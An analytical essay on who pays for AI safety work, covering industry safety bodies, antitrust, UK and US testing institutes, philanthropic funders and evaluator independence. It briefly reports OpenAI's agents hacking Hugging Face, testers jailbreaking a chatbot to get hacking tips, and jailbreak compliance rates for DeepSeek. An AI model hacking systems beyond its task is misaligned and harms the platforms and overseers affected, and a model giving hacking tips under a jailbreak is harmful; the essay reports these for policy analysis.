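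The group was also considering well-known people to run or advise the body, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The organisers had not yet contacted some of the people on the list, so being on it is only weak evidence that someone supports the plan.

Losing government backing changes the plan a great deal. The White House drafted an order to create a regulator run jointly with industry, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. Li links it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first. Both explanations could be true, and both rest on unnamed sources.

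Meta has taken part in looser arrangements but kept its distance from SAFA. It belongs to the Forum and signed a voluntary White House safety accord five days after the SAFA report. But Zuckerberg has questioned the need for new oversight, and the people behind the report didn't expect SAFA's first assessments to cover Meta's models. SAFA's standards could apply to Meta later if its models became capable enough.

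SAFA doesn't appear to have launched by early December 2026. In the latest related step, on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on dates for implementing it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Who can use the results

Several of these arrangements produce both a public good and a club good, as the table shows. The SAFA entries apply if industry provides most of SAFA's funding, as Hassabis suggested.

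| What developers supply together | Who pays | Who can use it | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's reports and jailbreak ratings | Six members | Anyone | Public |
| The Forum's exchange of threats and flaws | Six members | Companies that signed | Club |
| Research papers from the AI Safety Fund | Four members and charitable donors | Anyone | Public |
| Sensitive test sets from the fund | Four members and charitable donors | Safety teams, regulators and academics | Club |
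| Access to models with relaxed safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each other | Club |
| Findings of the 2025 cross-tests | OpenAI and Anthropic | Anyone | Public |
| SAFA's published standards | Mostly industry | Anyone | Public |
| SAFA's tests, if it runs any | Mostly industry | Developers it agrees to test | Club |

In the earlier coalition example, an open project attracts only about as many payers as it needs, while a members-only project grows towards the whole industry. The Forum's record fits this fairly well. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but the annual report still lists only the four founders as company supporters of the fund, whose research anyone can use. The agreement to share information about threats, which benefits only those who sign, covers all six members and may soon extend further. However, this is only one example of each kind of project, and the fund may never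 have asked Amazon and Meta for money.

One fee covers both the Forum's closed exchange and its public reports, so a company can't buy the exchange alone. The fact that all six members pay for the reports therefore need not contradict the prediction. Olson thought that many organisations similarly attract members with something only members can have and spend part of the income on a public good. This lets companies of similar size supply public goods without a dominant member, but only as many as the fee will cover.

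### Does competition law stand in the way?

American competition law prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade. Joint safety work may involve such an agreement, particularly if the companies decide together to release models more slowly.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a lawsuit in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Public replies to a public essay look like weak evidence of a binding deal, but even a weak lawsuit is expensive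 and gives company lawyers a reason to object to the next joint project.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Some AI companies went further than Amodei and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

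Officials were unsympathetic to the companies' request. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, thought that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

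The officials are probably right about most of the work in the table. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without raising concerns, provided they avoided subjects such as prices, output and business plans. The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks closely resembles that kind of sharing. Publishing a test or paying for research is even less like the deals the law is meant to stop.

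A joint slowdown is different because speed of improvement is one of the main things developers compete on. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat one as an agreement to restrict output. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. It requires courts to weigh a venture's benefits against its harms, and companies that notify the government in advance can be sued only for actual losses, not three times that amount.

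Hassabis's 30-day review falls between sharing a test and agreeing to a slowdown. It would be much like ordinary product testing if the body only reported its results and left each developer to decide about release. But if members promised one another not to release a model until it passed, they would be coordinating the timing of their products, which the 2014 statement doesn't cover.

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. But the department's assurance wouldn't stop customers from suing, and customers brought the September case. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted, because it has the companies meet regularly to set standards.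 The accord could help the companies show that their meetings have a legitimate purpose, but it's voluntary and can't change what the law prohibits, so full protection would have to come from Congress. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law is enough or companies need clearer guidance.

### Would the leaders write rules that suit themselves?

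Ferguson's remark about moats suggests a second objection, that large developers could use safety rules to keep out competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs limits but objected to the leaders choosing who writes them. As the head of a smaller rival, Gomez has his own interest in the matter, but his objection could still be right.

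A rule that treats all companies alike can still burden small ones more. If preparing a model for assessment costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups addresses this problem. Rules that apply only to models above a high level of capability would first affect the companies that proposed them.

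The exemption helps developers of open-weight models less, because anyone can download and run these models. After release, the developer can't withdraw the model or add a filter to copies that people already have. OpenAI could routinely meet a standard that requires developers to monitor users or fix flaws after release, but an open-weight developer of any size would find it nearly impossible. There may be good safety reasons for such a standard, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. But companies that sell access to closed models would also profit from it, so they have a conflict of interest in judging whether it is justified.

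Who controls the threshold therefore matters more than the exemption. Hassabis's design included a majority of independent board members and some seats for open-source representatives. SAFA's membership and scope were undecided when the report came out, and Li says some in the industry feared open-weight developers would struggle to take part in setting the standards. Gomez's charge would be much weaker if SAFA kept the independent majority, but hard to rebut if the three founders appointed the board and set the threshold.

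Hassabis's original plan would have led to the kind of binding law that a coercive leader might seek under hegemonic stability theory, but several comparable companies would have backed it, instead of one dominant one. Meta's resistance and the stalled order show how hard it is for such companies to impose terms on a large rival that doesn't want to join.

### What happens to a company that breaks the rules?

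None of these arrangements has much power over its members. The Forum's exchange is voluntary, so a company that finds a serious flaw can decide whether to report it. The published accounts of SAFA don't describe any enforcement powers. FINRA has them because American law requires most stockbrokers to belong to it, and SAFA would have no such law behind it unless the government returned to the plan.

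Rapid model releases make self-policing harder. David Robinson, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI until he resigned, told reporters that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" and that the time between generations of models is now a matter of weeks (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). A developer that skipped a 30-day review could be selling its next model before the others had agreed on a response.

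Hassabis expects prestige to help attract labs, because being tested by the body publicly marks a lab as one that matters. That may persuade companies to join, but it gives them little reason to accept a bad result. Certified auditors could give them a stronger reason. If large customers or insurers insisted on a certificate, a developer without one would lose business, even if no government stepped in. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favours independent standards and audits of this kind over a regulator that the White House controls. Keohane's argument about regimes also supports the idea, because a body that reliably shows who is keeping their promises makes it safer for the others to keep theirs, even if it cannot punish anyone.

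Developers can also already penalize a company by excluding it from their sharing of information about threats and flaws. This would hurt the company, which would learn of new jailbreaks later than its rivals. But safeguards against misuse are close to a weakest-link good, so much of the harm from weakening one company's safeguards would fall on the public.

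## What do governments supply, and does the leading AI power supply most?

Hegemonic stability theory is about states, so government spending is a more direct test of it than anything a company does. Britain's specialist institute for testing AI has about six times the budget of its American counterpart, even though the United States is the obvious candidate for dominant supplier because its companies make the most capable models.

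| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What outsiders get | Testing software, research, grants | Published evaluations, until June 2026 |

The AI Security Institute, which publishes the British figures, says it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* breaks down CAISI's funding into $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

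The gap is even wider when measured as a share of total government spending. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British institute's share.

Budgets are only a rough guide to how much a government shares. Tests don't help other countries if only ministers see the results, and a few programmers can write software that everyone uses. The American government also funds AI safety research through other agencies, such as the military research agency DARPA, so CAISI's budget understates the government's total contribution.

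### What the British institute gives away

The institute's most widely shared product is probably Inspect, which it released as open-source software in 2024. Someone writing a safety test in Inspect provides a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a way of scoring the result. The procedure can be a single question or can let the model use tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Inspect tests models from different developers, runs any model-written code in an isolated environment, and records each step so other people can check the score. Because the parts are separate, a tester can try a new model or a stricter scoring rule without rewriting the rest.

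Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect, and METR switched to Inspect from its own testing software. METR's switch shows how a public good saves work, since two organisations no longer have to maintain programs that do much the same job. The institute now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which makes open-source testing tools. If they stopped, everyone would keep the code, but somebody else would have to update it as models changed.

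The institute's own tests most directly help the developers whose models it tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. They then told OpenAI, which tried to fix the problem. Rivals learn little from a private report like this, but the chatbot becomes safer for the public, including Americans, who paid nothing for the test.

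American developers use the British institute's help. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, particularly if they concerned national security.

The AI Security Institute also runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and put total funding at £27 million, an average of at most £450,000 per project. Grantees can also get computing power.

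OpenAI is providing £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft is also contributing, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Earlier backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, the Canadian government's AI safety institute and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The journalist Greenberg quotes Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, calling international coordination on the problem "necessary".

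The Alignment Project raised about three times as much in well under a year as the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has in three years. The British government played the role of political entrepreneur that Arce and Sandler describe. It put in money early and gave companies a fund to join, and competing developers then paid into it. They may have given partly for good publicity, but that doesn't make the research any less useful.

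### Why does Britain pay?

Under Olson's theory, we would expect Britain to free ride on American tests instead. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and the only leading developer based there, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

The best explanation for Britain's free testing is that it gives Britain access to models. Britain can't order an American company to hand over an unreleased model, and threatening to keep the model out of a medium-sized market might not work. But it can offer free testing by capable people. In return, the institute sees models before release and learns how companies develop them, which helps British ministers prepare. This early information is a joint product of the testing.

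Britain also gets influence. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and the institute gives it a reason to be included when larger powers discuss AI. But prestige alone would probably not sustain funding of £66 million a year. The institute's advice also seems to reach people who use it, since its chief technology officer is the prime minister's adviser on AI.

A third possibility is that Britain has less to lose when testers find a serious flaw in an American model, since fixing it may delay an American product. The country that leads in AI may therefore be less keen on testing than a country that mostly buys the technology. This is speculation about motives, and Britain also cares about the industry. Its government presents alignment research as a way to build trust in technology that creates jobs.

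The United States benefits from British tests, and the two countries' institutes have an agreement to share research and testing. But there is no sign that American officials are free riding by spending less because Britain spends more, and American politics explains the small US budget well enough.

On AI testing, the United States is able to lead but unwilling, as it was in Kindleberger's account of the Depression. This is consistent with his theory, because he never claimed that a dominant country always pays. The British institute is harder for the theory to explain, because a middle-sized country is providing a shared good without waiting for the leader. A defender could reply that the institute's £66 million is far too little, and nobody has a good estimate of how much would be enough.

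### What CAISI tests

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it and refocused it on national security and foreign competition. His department made it industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It tests models for abilities that would help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and examines Chinese models for security flaws.

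Developers take part voluntarily. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models before and after release. It tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute that year. Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to testing. In May 2026, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the description of those three agreements from its website without explanation, though CAISI has continued to test models.

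Its best-known publication is an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dated 30 September 2025. Senator Budd (2026) cited it in a letter supporting the government's testing work. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Both DeepSeek and anyone choosing a model could use that result.

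The DeepSeek evaluation was also good advertising for American companies. NIST (2026) lists five priorities for CAISI, which include spreading the use of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China, but not supplying tests for other countries to use. The DeepSeek figures could still be right, but another government might want its own institute to check them.

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Members of Congress asked why in August, but CAISI still wasn't publishing five months after the halt, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The assessments have therefore gone from a public good to, at best, a club good. They may still help officials and the companies whose models CAISI examines, but other developers, foreign governments and the public no longer see the results.

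The results may not have much influence inside the government either. CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between senior officials and business leaders, and that the evaluations had little effect.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a second testing route, through the security services. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. National security officials build a secret benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating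 developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The order remains voluntary, so it doesn't make the United States a coercive leader. It does make the government a bigger customer for tests, but mostly for its own use. Keeping a cyberattack benchmark secret is sensible, but it means developers can't run the benchmark while building a model and outsiders can't check the threshold.

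The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they already do secret work for the Defense Department and don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes would leave the test secret, so they would improve its quality more than its usefulness to other countries.

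CAISI's independence has also become less certain. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. ABC News quotes critics who fear that politics could shape the findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring more money. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after a presidential order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most documents. The change is one of wording (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*).

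### Is CAISI short of money?

People who disagree on much else about AI think CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to write CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI, which is unsurprising because public money for testing saves developers from having to pay for it together.

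The most detailed estimate of CAISI's costs comes from IFP, which listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI and worked out the staff and computing each would need, assuming about $350,000 a year per technical employee. A basic CAISI would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for tracking progress and running the tests.

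IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget, and it checked its staffing estimates against the British institute, among others, so its figure isn't independent evidence that the British level of spending is right. But even IFP's basic version costs much more than CAISI has, so the smaller estimate is enough to conclude that CAISI can't do everything on the list.

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration requests another $16 million and 34 more positions for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million. NIST expects to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, but these targets mean little while the administration blocks publication. The increase works out to $4 million per additional report, although it would also pay for testing that never leads to a report.

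Congress may not provide the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved Obernolte's bill in June. According to Transformer, however, a House budget rule limits the funding the bill can authorise to $20 million. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) shows that the House's draft budget gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the president requested and well below the $844 million they received in 2026. A bigger CAISI would therefore have to compete with NIST's other work for funding.

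CAISI has a leadership problem that money wouldn't solve. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. Developers help CAISI voluntarily, so it depends on their trust, which is hard to build when the director keeps changing.

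### What the institutes do together

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as CAISI's did six months earlier, and describes the members' joint work fairly well.

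In their joint exercises, government institutes mostly work out how to test models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it made up facts about a text it was given. They used Inspect and a Singaporean equivalent called Moonshot, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's score, so a government that relies on another's tests needs to know whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the testing procedure.

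Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which compared the safeguards of two models across ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and people still had to check the grades that AI models gave. A small country has native speakers who know what counts as harmful locally, so it can contribute testing that American developers may neglect.

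In the third exercise, in 2025, the members tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The members concentrated on how to run such tests reliably and didn't try to rank the models.

These exercises fit the idea of a coalition without a dominant supplier, and Singapore, with about six million people, is an especially unlikely leader under Olson's theory. But such exercises cost little compared with testing each new frontier model before release. The network hasn't replaced that testing, which still depends on private arrangements between a developer and one or two governments.

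### What can rival states share?

China isn't in the network. It has a rough counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, which links existing universities and laboratories and isn't a new testing agency. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and the results of applying it to Chinese and American models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked think tank, drew up voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed in the first round. Foreign developers can therefore read and use some Chinese work, but there are no published budgets to compare with Britain's.

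Researchers cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues show that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often write AI safety papers with Americans. China has kept that position since, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

In a joint study, Yoshua Bengio, Robert Trager and their co-authors ask which safety work the two countries could share without undue risk. They check four kinds of work for four dangers: cooperation might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

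| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | Easier or harder to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may learn secrets about hardware or security | Easier |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting incidents | A country may steer the rules to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | The rival may use it to build stronger or harmful systems | Harder |
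| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Good tests can reveal secrets and ways to get more out of a model | Harder |

Protocols are easy to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be limited to claims that both sides agree to check, just as the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, allowed only sensors of an agreed resolution. Evaluations are more dangerous to share because testers look for the best performance a model can give, and the methods they use to get it can also be used to improve models. For example, telling a model to think step by step began as a prompting trick and is now built into the instructions of some models.

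These broad categories have important exceptions. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software such as Inspect probably reveals no secrets, even though they class infrastructure as harder overall. Tests for false or biased content are much safer to share than tests for weapons. The researchers compare risks by argument and historical example, without measuring how often cooperation has leaked anything, and they leave the benefits to later research.

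The ranking still suggests that rival powers are unlikely to split the cost of the most important tests. Rival countries can agree fairly safely on how to report an incident, but a test for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities contains information that each wants to keep from the other, so each will probably pay for its own. Verification might be worth more than its modest share of current budgets suggests, because a country is more likely to hold back if it can check that its rival is doing the same.

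A leader can also give safety technology away without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons couldn't go off by accident. This is close to a benevolent leader's reasoning, but it worked only because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A filter against misuse might be as easy to separate from the AI model it protects, but a better way to train models to follow instructions probably wouldn't be.

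### Could middle powers pool their testing?

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries without a dominant position in AI share testing facilities, fund safety institutes together and set up a common system for reporting incidents. Their essay, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. These countries would also require pre-release testing and an independent audit before companies could sell AI in their markets. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a plan before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

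Sharing the facilities would be cheap. If those five countries and the European Union split the cost of an institute as large as Britain's, each would pay £11 million a year. The group is a candidate for Snidal's smallest viable coalition, and it could survive the loss of a member, since the remaining five would pay only £13.2 million each. It would be harder to hire enough experts, because developers pay them far more than governments do, and to persuade developers to hand over unreleased models. British testers spent years building relationships with developers.

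The condition on market access is meant to solve the second problem. It would let a group of medium-sized countries act as the coercive leader described in the theory. No member could easily do this alone, because a company can skip one market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its Llama models out of the European Union. Skipping India, Japan and the European Union together would be much more expensive. But every member would have to risk going without the newest models for a while, and would be tempted to make a separate deal with a developer that threatened to stay away.

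## Who pays for independent evaluation, and can it stay independent?

Charities put far more money into safety work outside the developers than the British and American institutes do. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded mainly by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Many of these grants cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with the British institute's £66 million a year, but the gap is still large.

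Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Irving had been the British institute's chief scientist, so a donor trying to increase the supply of safety research may partly be moving scarce researchers from one organisation to another. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

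The table shows the larger funders in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
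| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. The forecast for Longview, for example, doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. Some money also appears twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total from all the listed funders in 2025 and would supply about 56% in 2026. Its share would fall even though its giving would more than double, because other donors' giving would grow faster.

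Universities get some of this money. Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, spread its $10 million over 27 grants. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval took 12 days from the first conversation, compared with about a year for the second round of the developers' AI Safety Fund.

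### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It expected to invest over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year, and eventually $25 billion in resilience and medicine. Resilience includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so only part of the money can reach evaluators. Zaremba lists independent institutions that evaluate models among the field's needs.

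Several older donors also have ties to developers. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic took part. Counting the OpenAI Foundation, five of the six funders in the table have a link to a developer whose models evaluators test.

Much more money may follow. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties $40 billion a year of possible giving to two stock-market listings. That is more than twenty times the expected total for 2026, though presumably most would go to other causes.

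Coefficient Giving is close to a dominant supplier of charitable money for AI safety, because it would probably give most of what it does even if no one else gave. If the new money arrives, people who own shares in developers could take over that role. Much like Olson's big beneficiary, they would gain from safety work that prevents a disaster, but they would lose money if an evaluator found a flaw that delayed a product. This gives them a good reason to fund research and tools, but less reason to fund investigations of companies they partly own.

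Donors who fear a catastrophe could bias the work in the other direction, because they may be reluctant to fund an evaluator that keeps finding models harmless. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents a diverse funding base as a way to maintain independence. That helps only if the donors have different interests, and most of the biggest ones share a concern about advanced AI.

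### What three evaluators accept

METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) each set different limits on their dealings with developers. Apollo tests whether models scheme against their users or developers. Former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded AVERI, which mainly develops standards and tools for audits and plans a few pilot audits of its own.

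| | METR | Apollo Research | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | Public benefit corporation | Non-profit |
| Sources of money | Donations and a small government contract | Fees, investors and some charity | Donations |
| Cash from developers | No | Yes, at market rates | No |
| Free use of models | Yes | OpenAI provides computing for its current assessment | Offers from five developers |
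| Gifts from developers' staff | No | No published rule | Yes, from non-executives |

METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. METR also lists the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little by advising the European AI Office.

METR has become stricter about donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, once said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such donations made up less than half of its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any money that a frontier developer's employee gives or directs. This rule will be harder to apply as more AI wealth goes to charity, because METR also takes grants from pooled funds, which may include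 money from those employees.

METR refuses developers' cash but still depends on them, because it needs their unreleased models and uses a lot of free computing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says more broadly that developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees.

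OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release. SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work to fit. AEF-1, an industry standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR on fees. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as in established industries. It won't accept payment that depends on its results, or other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation. Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund is a partial exception, but a pooled fund is much less of a threat to independence than a gift from one client.

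Apollo's new business poses the bigger risk. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a stated mission against profit. It raised money from investors to build tools for monitoring AI agents, and wants to sell them first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents. To protect its mission, Apollo has reserved a board seat for a director independent of the company and its funders, currently Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. But if Apollo sold monitoring software to a developer, it would have more to lose by criticising that developer's monitoring.

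AVERI's donors include Coefficient Giving and several current and former employees of frontier developers. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. AVERI accepts free computing credits but no cash from developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, works on insurance for AI and could profit if audits became routine, though it wouldn't necessarily want them to be lenient.

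Funding does the most harm to trust in an evaluator when it is undisclosed. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open about OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known this.

### The conflict that ruined Enron's auditor

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the companies they assess, using Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron as an example. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services. One of Andersen's accounting experts objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the account after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt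 in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed within a year.

Andersen had almost ninety years of reputation to lose, which should have kept it honest. A hypothetical example shows why reputation might not be enough. An evaluator earns $2 million a year from testing a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, so it would lose $10 million if reporting a serious flaw ended the contract. If it hides the flaw, there is a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would cost it $60 million in other business. The expected cost of hiding the flaw is therefore $12 million, only $2 million more than the cost of reporting it.

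If the evaluator also sells the developer $3 million of software a year, it has $25 million at stake and is better off financially if it hides the flaw. A rule that made it drop the client after two years would reduce that stake to $10 million, and it would again be better off reporting the flaw. A non-profit that takes no fees can face the same choice if it might lose access to future models by reporting a flaw.

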